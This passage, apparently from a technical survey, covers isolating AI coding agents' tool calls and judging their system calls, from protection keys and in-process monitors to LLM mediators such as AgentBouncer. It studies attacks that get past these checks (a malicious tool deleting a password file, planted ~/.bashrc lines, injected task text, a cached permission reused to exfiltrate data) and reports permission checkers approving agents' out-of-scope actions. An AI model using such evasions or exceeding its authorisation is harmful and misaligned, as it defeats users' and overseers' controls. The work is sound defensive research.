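Suppose A's thread has Landlock rules that let it read `/repo`, and B's thread has rules that don't. If B calls `openat` on `/repo/config.py`, the kernel refuses. But if A has already read the file, B can find the contents in shared memory. Reading memory takes no system call, so neither Landlock nor seccomp can check it. If A has opened the file but not read it, B can read it through the shared file descriptor.

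Hostile native code in B can also make A's thread act on B's behalf. It could replace a file name that A is about to use, or change a pointer so that A's thread runs a different function. The kernel would then apply A's rules to A's thread, as the harness intended, while the thread carried out B's request.

Landlock's developers don't expect it to separate threads, since "threads are not security boundaries", according to an erratum in the Linux kernel documentation. Landlock therefore lets any thread send signals to the others in its process, even if they have different rules. Per-thread rules are also awkward in languages such as Go, whose runtime normally chooses which thread runs each piece of code.

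Such rules can still catch mistakes. If a bug makes B's tool try to open a project file, the tool gets an error. But the rules can't contain code that has taken control of its thread.

### A worker that serves A and then B

The second difficulty is that harnesses often reuse worker threads. A worker that serves action A and then action B keeps both sets of restrictions, so it can't do anything that either action needs.

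The harness could create a new thread for each action and let it exit afterwards. A new thread inherits the restrictions of the thread that creates it, so an unrestricted thread has to create each one. *The Endokernel* (Im, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes such a thread, called the Queen, in one version of a monitor that runs inside the process it protects. In an ordinary harness, B could write to the unrestricted thread's memory and make it open any file the harness can open. Creating a new thread for each action is therefore of little use unless the harness also protects memory.

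### Separate views of one memory

Memory protection keys, a feature of recent Intel and AMD processors, can give parts of a program different access to the same memory. The operating system manages memory in pages, usually 4 KB each. A program can tag each page with a key from 0 to 15. A 32-bit processor register called PKRU holds two bits for each key, one that blocks all data access and one that blocks writing. Each thread has its own PKRU value, so A and B can run at the same time with different memory permissions.

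For the two actions, a builder might divide the process into four parts:

| Code now running | Monitor's data | A's data | B's data | Browser session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | No access | Read and write | No access | No access |
| Action B | No access | No access | Read and write | No access |
| Browser library | No access | No access | Only what B shares | Read and write |
| Monitor | Read and write | Read and write | Read and write | Read and write |

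A thread changes its view with the `WRPKRU` instruction, which is fast because it doesn't involve the kernel. But any code in the process can run this instruction, including B's, so the program needs guarded entry points, known as call gates. A gate changes the view, checks the new value and transfers control to a fixed function in the other part. If B jumps into the middle of the gate with its own PKRU value, the check fails and the program stops.

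The browser library could give B a single entry point that fetches a page from an approved site. B could use the open session through it, but could not read the session's cookies or call the library's other functions.

Keys stop B from reading or writing another part's data, but not from executing that part's code, so the monitor also has to make sure that no usable `WRPKRU` instruction exists outside the gates. It scans code before letting it run, and then keeps the code read-only. The scan has to consider every byte position, because an x86 processor can start executing in the middle of a longer instruction.

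### Why memory isolation and system-call control need each other

Protection keys restrict the program, but the kernel can reach all of a process's memory. The keys usually still apply, however, when B uses `write` to ask the kernel to send A's data over a connection. Im and colleagues learned from a failed attempt that the processor enforces the thread's current view even while the kernel copies data for an ordinary call.

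Other kernel interfaces don't enforce the keys. Linux, for example, presents a process's memory as a special file, and reading that file bypasses the restrictions in PKRU. Some system calls can change a page's key or replace the page. B can't read A's data directly, but it could have the kernel read it. Security researchers call a trusted program that can be misused this way a confused deputy. To prevent this misuse, a monitor has to check the system calls that could undo the memory isolation.

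A monitor inside the process, in turn, can't control system calls unless its own memory is protected. Otherwise B could rewrite the list of files it's allowed to open, or change the label that shows which action is running. Protection keys prevent B from changing either.

The monitor can become a confused deputy too, because its own view includes everything. If it made B's `write` call with that view, the kernel would accept a pointer to A's data. The monitor must either check every pointer B supplies or return to B's view just before making the call.

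### Making system calls only through the monitor

Yang, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2024), in *Making 'syscall' a Privilege not a Right*, describe a mechanism called nexpoline that forces every ordinary system call through a monitor in the same process. One version uses Syscall User Dispatch, a Linux feature that blocks or allows a thread's system calls according to a switch in the program's memory. On its own, the feature offers no security, because any code can change the switch. Nexpoline puts the switch on a page that untrusted code can read but not write. A system call then goes through these steps:

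1. The tool's code enters the gate, which saves the processor registers.
2. The gate gives the thread the monitor's view of memory and checks that it has set the right value.
3. The thread moves to a protected stack and sets its switch to "allow".
4. The monitor examines the request, then makes the system call or refuses it.
5. The gate sets the switch back to "block", restores the tool's view and returns.

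Code that skips the second step can't change the switch, because it has no write access to the page. If it makes a system call directly, the kernel turns the call into a signal that the monitor handles. Each thread has its own switch, so opening A's switch doesn't let B make system calls.

The other version works on kernels without Syscall User Dispatch. It uses a seccomp filter that accepts system calls only from one region of memory. All threads have the same filter, so B might try to use a system-call instruction that the monitor placed there for A. Nexpoline therefore hides the region from untrusted code, writes the instruction at a random address in it for each call, and removes the instruction afterwards. If B guesses the wrong address, it triggers a trap. With n threads making calls and s possible positions, a single guess succeeds with probability n/s, or roughly 1 in 65,000 for 16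 threads and about a million positions. The builder also has to limit how many child processes the code can create, or an attacker could use each child for another guess.

On a 2.8 GHz Intel processor, nexpoline added about 250 cycles, or roughly 0.09 microseconds, to most calls. Intercepting a simple call through `ptrace` took more than 33,000 cycles in total. Nexpoline added 950 cycles to opening a file, raising the total from 2,435 to 3,385, because the monitor also checked whether the program was opening the special memory file.

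In tests with the web server NGINX, throughput fell by at most 5.3% with Syscall User Dispatch and 2.8% with the seccomp version. The largest slowdowns for the database Redis were 6.1% and 7.1%, respectively. A sandbox that relied only on the kernel's restrictions slowed both programs by less than 1%, but couldn't apply policies as flexible.

Nexpoline needs neither administrator rights nor a modified kernel, but it has to redirect the system calls in a program's libraries. This takes extra work for languages such as Go that don't use the standard C library. The monitor must also block io_uring, debugging calls and a few other system calls. The published version separates one trusted part from one untrusted part, so A and B would still share a view.

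### Separate rights for several parts

*Endokernel* (Yang, Im and colleagues, 2024) extends nexpoline to several untrusted parts, called subprocesses. Each subprocess has its own memory, files and entry points, and a policy that specifies which system resources it may use, which other subprocesses it may call and what memory it may share.

These rights belong to the subprocess rather than the thread, so one worker can run A's code, return to the harness and then run B's code with different permissions. The monitor stores the policies in its own memory and can switch between them, so the worker doesn't accumulate restrictions as it would with Landlock or seccomp.

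File descriptors keep the same numbers throughout the process, but the monitor records which subprocess owns each one. If A opens `/repo/config.py` as descriptor 9, B can't read from descriptor 9 unless A shares it. The monitor also guards against the check-to-use race by copying any in-memory argument it needs to examine.

Keeping the monitor's records in step with the kernel is harder. While one thread closes a file, another may open a different file under the same number. The monitor can't hold a lock throughout every system call, because one slow network request would stop other threads from making calls. Instead, whenever permissions change, it keeps the lower of the old and new permissions on record until the call finishes. It lowers the record before a call that removes access, and raises it only after a call that grants access has finished. A race can therefore cause an unnecessary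 refusal but not an improper approval.

A forked child receives a copy of the whole process, including A's memory, even if B requested the fork. In the Endokernel, the monitor therefore keeps running in the child, and if the child starts a new program, the monitor loads first.

The Endokernel reduced the performance of network programs by about 1.5–5% and of most processor-heavy tasks by less than 4%. Programs that made many small file operations slowed by 4–55%. Each system call took an extra 0.5–2 microseconds, which matters little when a program reads large blocks but can more than double the time of a one-byte read. A build that opens thousands of small files would resemble the programs that made many small file operations, and is better suited to a separate process anyway.

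Yang and colleagues also divided NGINX so that its request parser and encryption library ran in separate subprocesses. Throughput fell by less than 10%, and by 3–5% in the fastest version. In a compatibility test, the Endokernel passed 1,848 of the 1,926 cases that ordinary Linux passed. The prototype ran on a kernel with added hardware support and a small fix for a crash in signal handling.

### Asking which part is making the call

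The Endokernel's monitor runs inside the process, while *GARMR* (Voulimeneas, Mechelinck and colleagues, 2021) puts its monitor outside. Garmr protects programs that other systems have already used protection keys to divide.

When a thread makes a system call that could break the isolation, Garmr stops it with `ptrace` and checks the thread's PKRU register to see which memory it can currently access. At the time, `ptrace` couldn't read PKRU directly, so Garmr made the thread read it by running an instruction stored on a page the program couldn't alter. The register's value shows whether the thread is running trusted or untrusted code, so Garmr can refuse a call from untrusted code that it would accept from trusted code.

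This could also help with attribution. If A and B had different PKRU values, a supervisor could read the register to tell whose code made a call, even if the same worker had served both. The register value would be reliable for this only as long as the gates were sound. Voulimeneas and colleagues tested only two levels of trust, but expect the method to work with more.

Using `ptrace` for every system call would be slow, so a small addition to the kernel passes only selected calls to the monitor and blocks access to sensitive files itself. For programs with several threads, Garmr assigns a monitor thread to each one and stops any thread from changing code while another is scanning it.

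The average overhead was 0.47% when protecting encryption keys in three server programs, 0.33% for code that programs could execute but not read, 1.43% for protected copies of return addresses, and 4.10% for a scheme that protected pointers to code. Most of the 4.10% came from the isolation scheme itself, which averaged 3.87% without Garmr. These figures cover calls that threaten the memory isolation. A mediator that also checked every file A or B opened would have to stop the program far more often.

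### Changing the kernel

Both monitors have to track for themselves what each part of a process may do. In *μSWITCH*, by Peng, Liu and colleagues, the kernel does more of this work by giving each part its own seccomp filter, file descriptors, working directory and credentials.

The program records the number of the current part in a page that it shares with the kernel and protects with a key. When a thread next makes a system call, the kernel reads the number and switches to that part's filter and files. If the part makes no system call, the kernel never has to switch. Threads can be in different parts at the same time, so A's and B's workers would each have the right filter, and a worker could switch between the two filters.

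Peng and colleagues measured 129 nanoseconds for a call into another part of the same process and back, compared with more than 7 microseconds between processes. Isolating the network library of a small web server this way added 5.8% overhead, whereas using separate processes added 63.3%. But users have to run a modified kernel, which most developers of coding agents can't require.

Light-weight contexts also need changes to the operating system. They give one process several views of memory. Each view has its own page tables, which the processor uses to find and protect memory. Light-weight contexts don't need protection keys, but every switch goes through the kernel. The median switch took 2.01 microseconds. The same web server ran with 19.4% overhead.

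*Domain Page-Table Isolation* (Canella, Kogler and colleagues, 2021) describes a kernel module that changes page tables for a narrower purpose. The module makes a system call's arguments read-only or inaccessible to the program while the kernel checks and uses them, which prevents the check-to-use race. It also works on processors without protection keys. However, the version for system calls only separates the program from the kernel, so it doesn't isolate A from B.

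### WebAssembly

WebAssembly, a portable format for compiled code, can isolate tools without protection keys or a special kernel. The runtime gives each tool its own memory and keeps every memory access within it. A tool can make system calls only through the runtime, which can apply a separate policy to each running copy, so it is simple to attribute each call.

Developers have to compile the tool for WebAssembly, and Peng and colleagues note that this can slow code by 40–55%. The runtime also offers only some of Linux's system calls. These limits are acceptable for a tool that formats text or parses a document, but they make WebAssembly impractical for an existing test suite that starts compilers and databases. A bug in the runtime could still expose the rest of the process.

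### Known weaknesses

Isolation within a process has a poor security record. Yang and colleagues list 17 kinds of attack on systems that use protection keys, five of them new. They report that the Endokernel prevents all 17, while ERIM, an influential earlier system, prevents none. Voulimeneas and colleagues found two new flaws in another system while building Garmr, which stopped 10 of the 11 kinds of attack they considered.

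Most of these weaknesses arise because the kernel treats the process as a single unit. Signals can interrupt a thread while it is changing its view, and the kernel saves and restores the PKRU value when it handles them. Races between threads can make the monitor's records wrong. New kernel features may offer other ways to reach memory, so a monitor should refuse any system call it doesn't recognise. The systems also depend on the monitor having no bugs, and they are not designed to prevent side-channel attacks, in which one part infers another's secrets from effects such as timing.

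Another limit is that there are only 16 keys, of which Im and colleagues could use 14 for parts of the program. That would be enough for the twelve simultaneous tool calls in OpenHands' demonstration, with two keys left for the harness and its shared libraries. Programs can reassign keys to support more parts, but switching between them becomes slower when many are active.

Keys also apply to whole pages, and language runtimes often put unrelated objects on the same page. The usual Python runtime, for example, updates a counter in most objects whenever code starts or stops using them, so even a tool that only reads an object may need permission to write to its page. To isolate A from B, a builder would probably need to give each its own interpreter and memory pool, which removes much of the convenience of sharing a process.

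### No tests with agents

No known study has evaluated protection keys in an AI agent's harness. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) lists protection keys and WebAssembly among the ways to isolate code that agents write, but does not test either. The systems described in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) isolate agents at other levels. IsolateGPT, for example, controls the interfaces between an agent's third-party components, and ceLLMate restricts a browser agent's web requests.

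Pirch and colleagues saw no attempt in current agents to isolate tools from each other the way an operating system isolates processes. They propose giving each tool call only the data it needs, with explicit channels for input and output. This would address a leak that memory protection can't prevent, which arises because the results of different tools normally enter the same model context.

The measurements from web servers and databases are therefore only a rough guide. They don't show how often a language runtime would cross between parts, how many existing tools would still work with their memory divided, or whether hostile code in B could obtain A's rights while both were running.

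### Choosing between one process and several

Speed is rarely a good reason to run two actions in the same process. If an action in a separate process called back into the harness 100 times, at 7 microseconds per call, the calls would take about 0.7 milliseconds. That is negligible for a shell command that takes several seconds. But a library that exchanged a million calls with the harness would need about 7 seconds for them, compared with 0.13 seconds under μSwitch, so isolating it within the process could be worthwhile.

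Shared state is a better reason to share a process, but it doesn't always require one. The harness can often put the browser session in a separate process and let B send it requests over a private connection. That process can check each address before fetching the page. The builder can then rely on the kernel's process boundary instead of dividing the harness's memory.

A builder should therefore use separate processes by default. Isolation within a process makes sense only if the actions must work directly on the same objects in memory, or call each other so often that switching processes would take up most of the running time. If the tool can run as WebAssembly, that is usually the easier option. Protection keys suit native code on machines whose processor and kernel the builder controls.

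Even with a boundary between actions inside the process, the harness should run under a process-wide sandbox that allows only what its actions collectively need. If action B breaks through the inner boundary, it gains action A's permissions, but the sandbox still blocks access to the user's SSH keys. If the builder can't create a reliable inner boundary, the process should run only actions that can safely share the same permissions.

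## Deciding whether a system call fits the action

Once a mediator has held a system call, protected its arguments and identified the action behind it, it needs a rule for allowing or refusing the call. The rules for actions A and B were short enough to write by hand, but a coding agent may start dozens of actions in one task, and nobody knows in advance what they will be. Rules for these actions can come from a fixed profile, permissions declared for each tool, a formal model or the user's request. Alternatively, a language model can judge each call when it arrives.

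### Fixed profiles

A fixed profile lists what any program may do. It suits resources that nearly every program needs, such as system libraries, and takes very little time to check. But it doesn't work for requests that are appropriate for one task and not another. Joos and Pradel's example is `~/.bashrc`, a file of commands that the shell runs when it starts. An agent adding a directory to the shell's search path needs to write to this file, but an agent updating a README doesn't. A fixed profile must allow both agents to write to it or neither, and allowing both is risky because a malicious line in the file would run whenever the user opened a terminal.

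Wang and Zheng note that the right decision may also depend on a value that doesn't exist until the agent is running, such as the arguments of a command the model has just written.

### Permissions declared for each tool

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) adapts Android's permission system to MCP servers. Each server comes with a manifest that lists which of 18 capabilities it needs, such as reading files or making outgoing connections. The user then approves a specific directory or web address for each capability. A container enforces the choice by giving the server only the approved directories and blocking other network destinations.

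Language models can write most of these manifests. Bühler and colleagues used them to generate manifests for 296 popular servers and sent 96 of the manifests to the servers' developers. Those who replied judged 80.9% correct without changes.

Declared permissions work well for tools with a narrow purpose. The malicious `validate_patch` tool, for example, only needed to read a patch and the repository, so a manifest limited to those permissions would have prevented it from deleting a system file. A shell tool can't have such a narrow manifest, because it needs the permissions of whatever commands it runs. All calls to one server also share its permissions, and Bühler and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't stop misuse within those permissions.

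It also matters who declares the permissions. Kashyap and colleagues point out that ActPlane lets the agent declare some of its own rules at run time, so an attacker could plant text that influences them. ContractWarden, which also uses eBPF, avoids this problem by having the user authorise a contract for each task, but that requires their attention every time.

### Rules translated from a formal model

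Written policies can contain mistakes, so *ClawLess* proposes checking them mathematically before the agent starts. Its model covers entities (files, processes, sockets and devices) and three scopes, or levels of trust: a sandbox for downloaded scripts, the agent, and the monitor that supervises both. For each entity e and scope s, P(e, s) is a set of permissions drawn from Read, Write, Append, NoExecute and Visible. Visible lets the agent refer to a credential without reading it.

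The basic rule is that a less trusted scope never has more permissions than a more trusted one:

P(e, Sandbox) ⊆ P(e, Agent) ⊆ P(e, Monitor)

NoExecute is a restriction, but counting it as a permission makes the rule work, because trusted software should be the least likely to run unknown code. Another rule applies NoExecute to every file in the agent's scope, so downloaded scripts have to run in the sandbox. An SMT solver, which checks whether logical statements are consistent, compares the configuration with these rules and reports a conflict if a developer lets the agent run a script directly.

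A compiler then translates the permissions into rules for system calls. The translation is not one-to-one, because several calls may do the same thing and one call may need two permissions. For example, `sendfile` copies data between files or sockets, so it needs Read for the source and Write for the destination.

The solver can verify that a configuration follows the rules, but not that the rules suit the task. If the rules let the agent write anywhere in `/repo`, a verified policy would still let action B overwrite the project's code while fetching documentation. Actions A and B would also share permissions, since both belong to the agent's scope. A builder could give each action its own scope but would then have to find rules for each one.

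The design published in *ClawLess* checks system calls at a tracepoint, which can't refuse them, so the design's user-space kernel would have to block them. *ClawLess* reports no experiments, so it is unclear how many attacks the design would stop or how often it would obstruct ordinary work.

### Rules derived from the user's request

Sapien (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write a policy for each task before the agent begins, then checks every tool call against that policy. The model normally receives only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so a hostile web page can't influence it. In a worst-case analysis, where an attacker fully controls the agent, the policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark. Agents completed nearly as many tasks with Sapien as without it.

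However, Sapien relies on tools behaving as documented, so it could allow a call to `validate_patch` and would not detect the deletion inside the tool. Writing such a policy for system calls would be harder, because the model would have to predict which files a test suite will open.

A mediator can avoid that prediction by judging a request when it arrives. Argus does this for operations that its simpler checks can't settle, and AgentBouncer does it for any request that its profile and earlier decisions don't cover.

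### How AgentBouncer decides

AgentBouncer runs the agent's tools in a container and uses seccomp to pause calls that affect files, programs, network connections or other processes. It converts each call into an access request with an operation, a resource and, for files, an access mode. For example, opening `/dev/null` to discard output becomes `open`, `/dev/null` and write. The mode is always read or write, so one rule can cover many similar calls. A network proxy puts web requests into the same form.

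AgentBouncer then looks for a decision in four places and stops at the first match:

1. **Exact cache.** If the model has already decided the same request during this run, AgentBouncer reuses the answer, whether it was to allow or refuse.
2. **Fixed profile.** The default profile has 60 permissions for things most tasks need, such as running programs in `/bin` and reading libraries in `/lib`. It contains no refusals, because Joos and Pradel didn't want to tune it to the attacks in their tests.
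3. **Promoted folders.** When the model allows a request, it can extend the permission to a parent folder. If a test writes one file to its temporary folder, for example, the model may allow all further writes there.
4. **Language model.** If nothing matches, the model decides, and AgentBouncer stores the answer in the exact cache.

Because promoted folders come third, a broad permission can't override an earlier refusal of the same request.

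The model receives the user's task, the current tool call, the tool's description, the agent's stated reason for the call and the access request. It doesn't receive the output of earlier tools, where an attacker could have hidden instructions. It judges whether the request is necessary for the task and the tool call, and whether it is safe:

- It refuses an unsafe request, however necessary it seems.
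- It allows a safe request that is clearly necessary.
- In between, it needs to be more certain that a request is safe if the need for it is less clear.

The last rule lets the agent explore. Writing a scratch script to `/tmp` is clearly safe, so the model can allow it before anyone knows whether the script will be useful.

When a tool finishes, AgentBouncer adds a list of the model's refusals to the output that goes back to the agent. Argus gives similar feedback, but ends the session after too many forbidden attempts.

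Joos and Pradel don't explain how AgentBouncer prevents a file name from changing after the check. A builder who copies the design would have to add one of the protections described earlier, such as fixed Landlock rules.

### The hidden deletion in `validate_patch`

The `validate_patch` attack shows how these steps work together. The agent has written a fix for a software issue and calls the tool to check that the patch applies cleanly. While the tool runs, a process opens `/dev/null` for writing, which the fixed profile allows.

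When the tool then tries to delete the password file, `/etc/gshadow`, neither the caches nor the profile covers the request, so it goes to the model. The model denies it because the deletion is harmful and unrelated to checking a patch. The tool still checks the patch as advertised, and the agent resolves the issue. A defence that could only block whole tool calls would have had to block the patch check as well to prevent the deletion.

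### What the evaluation measured

Joos and Pradel built 340 attacks from 85 malicious goals, such as stealing data, changing sensitive files or giving an attacker remote control. They adapted the goals from RedCode-Exec, an existing collection of risky code. They delivered each goal in four ways:

- instructions inserted into the task description;
- a malicious tool that also did something useful;
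- a malicious script already on the machine, with inserted instructions to run it;
- malicious code in the repository that ran during tests or when a program imported the project.

Each attack was paired with a real programming task from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of GitHub issues with hidden tests that check the agent's fix. GPT-5.6 Luna was both the agent's model and the judge.

Without a defence, 99.41% of the attacks succeeded. AgentBouncer reduced this to 10.59%, or 36 attacks. In 85 runs without an attack, the agent solved 72.94% of its tasks with AgentBouncer, compared with 71.47% when unsupervised. This suggests that AgentBouncer does little or no harm to the agent's performance, though the difference is too small to show an improvement.

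At least one wrongful refusal occurred in 3.42% of harmless tool calls, but only 0.25% of harmless calls failed as a result. Many programs can keep working after a request is refused. For example, `ls` reads `/etc/passwd` to find the names of file owners, and shows their numeric IDs if it can't.

AgentBouncer added an average of 47 seconds to each task, which otherwise took about a minute. Model calls added $0.0036 per task. The delay is acceptable for an agent working in the background, but someone waiting for an answer would notice it.

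The results were similar when DeepSeek V4.1 Flash served as both agent and judge, with 7.65% of attacks succeeding and 0.40% of harmless tool calls failing. But Joos and Pradel tested only one agent, and their attacks weren't designed specifically to get around AgentBouncer.

### How other defences compared

The same evaluation included five other defences and a version of AgentBouncer that refused everything outside its fixed profile:

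| Defence | What it checks | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks solved without an attack | Harmless tool calls that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 99.41% | 71.47% | – |
| AgentSpec | Tool calls, against fixed rules | 28.82% | 63.53% | 25.87% |
| LlamaGuard-Prompt | The initial prompt | 84.12% | 75.29% | – |
| LlamaGuard-Tool | Each tool call | 11.47% | 1.18% | 71.57% |
| Drift | Each tool call, against a plan | 83.53% | 67.06% | 1.04% |
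| AgentSentinel | System events, after they occur | 33.82% | 76.47% | 2.48% |
| AgentBouncer | System calls, before they occur | 10.59% | 72.94% | 0.25% |
| AgentBouncer without a model | System calls, against its profile only | 0.00% | 8.24% | 13.91% |

Defences that checked only prompts or tool calls handled hidden behaviour poorly. Drift stopped none of the attacks that used a malicious tool or poisoned repository, because the tool calls fitted its plan. LlamaGuard-Tool stopped most attacks, but only by refusing so many calls that the agent could hardly work.

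AgentSpec blocked many attacks with a rule against running Python, but the rule also prevented the agent from testing its own code. AgentSpec's results may be too favourable, since its rules were written for the same collection from which Joos and Pradel took the attacks.

AgentSentinel could detect hidden behaviour, but in 24 attacks the full damage occurred even though it killed the process. It also made 63.7 model calls per task, about eight times as many as AgentBouncer.

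The version of AgentBouncer without a model stopped every attack, but the agent solved only 8.24% of its tasks. The agent never managed to save its changes to the source code, and it solved those tasks only because the benchmark accepts a patch submitted as text.

Joos and Pradel conclude that a fixed policy can't anticipate open-ended work. Their result supports this for a profile meant to serve every task, but it doesn't show that fixed rules for a single action would do as badly. The profile didn't let the agent write to the repository, which nearly every programming task requires. If an action is known to require editing `/repo`, the harness can use Landlock to allow this in advance. A fairer test would compare the model with fixed rules written for each action.

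### How 28,167 decisions needed 7.8 model calls

The fixed profile handled 96.69% (about 27,200) of AgentBouncer's 28,167 decisions per task, and the two caches handled another 3.28% (about 920). The model made only 7.8 per task.

Joos and Pradel replayed the recorded requests to estimate how much time and money it would take to send all of them to the model. At 3.3 seconds a call, the decisions for one task would have taken 25.5 hours and cost about $13. With the profile and caches, they took about 25 seconds and cost less than half a cent.

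Most of AgentBouncer's decisions are therefore lookups of stored permissions, and the quality of those permissions matters as much as the model's judgement. In two of the 36 successful attacks, the cache was too permissive. In one of these, a harmless `grep` command tried to read `/sys/devices/system/cpu/online`, which lists the processors in use. The model allowed this and extended the permission to all of `/sys`, which holds kernel information and settings. A malicious tool later read a kernel setting there without the model reviewing the request.

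This setting wasn't very sensitive, and the model allowed the same access in other tests. But the mistake could be more serious in a folder that mixed ordinary files with credentials.

### Attacks that the model allowed

Most of the other successful attacks involved steps that didn't look harmful on their own, such as reading a system file without sending it anywhere. The model usually had better evidence when an attack tried to send data out. In one example, it allowed a program to read a configuration file in three of the four kinds of attack, but then refused every attempt to send the contents to an unrelated server. Rules that consider several events together can handle such sequences more systematically.

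The model also doesn't receive the content that a program writes to a file. Five of the 20 attacks that put malicious commands in `~/.bashrc` succeeded, because a harmful line produced the same access request as a harmless one. Joos and Pradel suggest showing the content to the model.

This is difficult because a program opens a file before writing to it. The mediator would also have to hold the later `write` calls, and a program can split its text among several of them. For ordinary project files, it may be easier to hold back an action's changes, as Sandlock can, and judge the finished files before accepting them. But if another process reads a file immediately, the mediator may have to decide before the text is complete.

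An attacker can also influence the judge indirectly. AgentBouncer withholds tool output from the judge, but the user's task, the tool call and the agent's reason may still contain planted text. Attacks that inserted instructions into the task succeeded 14.12% of the time, compared with 7.06% for other attacks. Most of the successful attacks weren't clearly harmful, so the inserted text seems mainly to have made doubtful requests look like something the user intended.

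### What a model needs to know to judge necessity

A model can't reliably judge whether a request is necessary if nobody has stated the limits of the task. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou et al., 2026) tested the automatic permission checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. These checkers judge tool calls rather than system calls, but they face the same problem.

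In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The benchmark allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention this. The agent proposed deleting someone else's files, and the checker approved the proposal.

Across the tests, the three checkers approved 54–93% of actions outside the intended limits. Of the 143 such actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor earlier tool output. A stronger model didn't consistently help. When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules and repeated the checks, the share of wrongful approvals fell from 67–92% to 8–26%. The checkers also refused fewer legitimate actions.

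These results suggest that a harness should give the judge explicit limits for each action as well as the user's original sentence. For B, it could specify that the action only needs to read pages on `docs.example.org` and doesn't need to open project files. The tests used ordinary requests without attackers, so they don't show how well this would work against deliberate manipulation.

Codex's mistakes also point to a risk in weighing necessity against safety. In one set of tests that stated the rules, its checker classed 76 of 84 forbidden actions as probably not authorised by the user. It still approved 16 of them, usually because the effects seemed small or reversible. AgentBouncer's third rule permits a similar compromise, which is reasonable for a scratch file in `/tmp`. But the mediator should refuse a request that breaks a stated limit, even if the likely damage is small.

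Withholding tool output from the judge can also lead it to approve actions it should reject. Yang and colleagues found that, when the rules were stated, adding this output reduced wrongful approvals from 9% to 2% across the models they tested. For instance, a command to cancel a job might contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appeared in an earlier result. For system calls, the supervisor can partly avoid this problem by looking up facts itself, such as the owner of a file, without passing on text that an attacker may have written.

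### A permission granted to A and used by B

AgentBouncer runs tool calls one after another, so it keeps only one current context. If a harness ran A and B together without changing this design, B's context could replace A's while A was still running. The model might then refuse the tests access to `/repo`, because fetching documentation doesn't require it. If A's context were current instead, the model might let malicious code in B read the project. Attributing each held system call to the correct tool call would prevent both errors.

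It wouldn't fix the cache, however, because the cache's entries don't record which action received a permission. They also last for the whole run. Suppose A and B make these requests:

1. A's test runner asks to read `/repo/config.py`. The model allows it because the tests need the file.
2. B asks to fetch a page from `docs.example.org`. The model allows this and extends the permission to every address on the site.
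3. Malicious code in B asks to read `/repo/config.py`. The exact cache contains the answer from step 1, so AgentBouncer allows it.
4. The code requests an address on `docs.example.org` that contains text from the file. The permission from step 2 covers the request.

The project's data has now reached the site's server, and the model never judged either harmful step. Joos and Pradel didn't test this sequence. It is an inference from their algorithm, and it assumes that the judge would have refused step 3 if it had received the request. But in the `/sys` attack, one tool call did use a permission that the model had granted during another. B could use A's permission even after A had finished.

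The same cache can also block legitimate work. If B requests `/repo/config.py` first and the model denies the request, the exact cache will deny A's later request for the same file. The test results would then depend on which action requested the file first.

Joos and Pradel assume that a decision remains valid throughout a run because the user's task stays the same. That assumption is weak when actions have different purposes, because the model judges what is necessary for the current tool call as well as for the overall task. They acknowledge that a resource may also change. If the model allows a script to run and an attacker then rewrites it, the cache will allow the new version. The script would still need permission for any new file or network access, which limits the damage.

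Released products have had similar problems. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) examined 17 security advisories in which an approval failed to limit what the software did. In five of them, the approval remained valid after something like a script, a symbolic link or a setting changed.

### Keeping a separate cache for each action

The mediator can fix this by including the action's identifier in every cache entry. An entry would then apply to one combination of action, operation, resource and access mode. In step 3, B's request wouldn't match A's permission, so the model would judge it as part of fetching documentation. Promoted folders need the same identifier. OpenAI's Agents SDK similarly ties each user's decision on a tool call to the call's identifier and a fingerprint of its arguments.

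Separate caches require more model calls. If each of 20 actions had to repeat three decisions that a shared cache would have stored, the task would need 60 extra calls. At AgentBouncer's average speed, these calls would add more than three minutes if they ran one after another.

The mediator can still share some decisions across actions. If the model refuses a deletion because it would be harmful under any circumstances, that refusal can apply to every action. A permission that depends on what one action needs should apply only to that action, so the model would have to report which reason it used. The mediator shouldn't share a permission merely because one request looks safe, since reading the project and contacting a website are each harmless alone, but an action that can do both may not be.

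An action's permissions should end when its last process exits or, for a tool that runs inside the harness, when its last task ends. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested a similar idea with Portico, which gives an agent temporary permissions for part of a task. Portico rejected all ten attempts to use a permission after that part had ended, while a version that never withdrew permissions allowed all ten.

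Portico handled one request at a time. Santos-Grueiro warns that a concurrent system must either keep requests and withdrawals of permission in a consistent order or recheck the permission just before the operation takes effect. If a model takes three seconds to answer, the harness may cancel the action in the meantime, so the supervisor should confirm that the action is still active before it lets a held call proceed.

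### Keeping the model within fixed limits

Fixed rules can add protection beyond the model's judgement. In Sapien, a language model can make some of the checks on a tool call, but its approval can't override the fixed parts of the policy. A system-call mediator can similarly use Landlock to enforce fixed limits. If B runs in its own process without access to `/repo`, the kernel won't open project files for it, even if the model misjudges the call or a cached permission would allow it.

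Declared permissions for tools with a narrow purpose can add to these fixed limits. The model can judge the remaining requests. For example, it can decide whether a command that is allowed to edit the project has a good reason to change its deployment script.

This makes unexpected needs less convenient to handle, because an action that needs a file outside its limits has to restart in a new process with a wider policy. If the two actions share a process, the mediator depends on isolation within that process and on separate cache entries.

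## Enforcing rules that depend on earlier system calls

Some rules can't be enforced by checking a single system call, however much the mediator knows about it. If a project requires the agent to run the tests before committing, the call that starts `git commit` looks the same whether the tests passed, failed or never ran. If a rule forbids sending data from `.env` over the network, the call that opens a connection doesn't show whether the connection will carry an API key from that file. To enforce either rule, the mediator has to keep a record of earlier events.

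*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that may upload a status report to a public site but may not send out the company's list of servers. The agent uploads the report, copies the server list over it and runs the identical upload command again. A mediator should allow the first upload and refuse the second, but only the copy in between distinguishes them.

### How common these rules are

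Zheng and colleagues built ActPlane to enforce such rules, after studying the instruction files that 64 software projects give to agents. Of the 2,116 statements in those files, 1,361 told the agent to do something or avoid it. A computer system could check 83% of these instructions, but that figure overstates what a system-call mediator can enforce:

| What a check needs | Share of instructions | Example |
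|---|---|---|
| The contents of a file | 38% | Prefer `const` to `let` |
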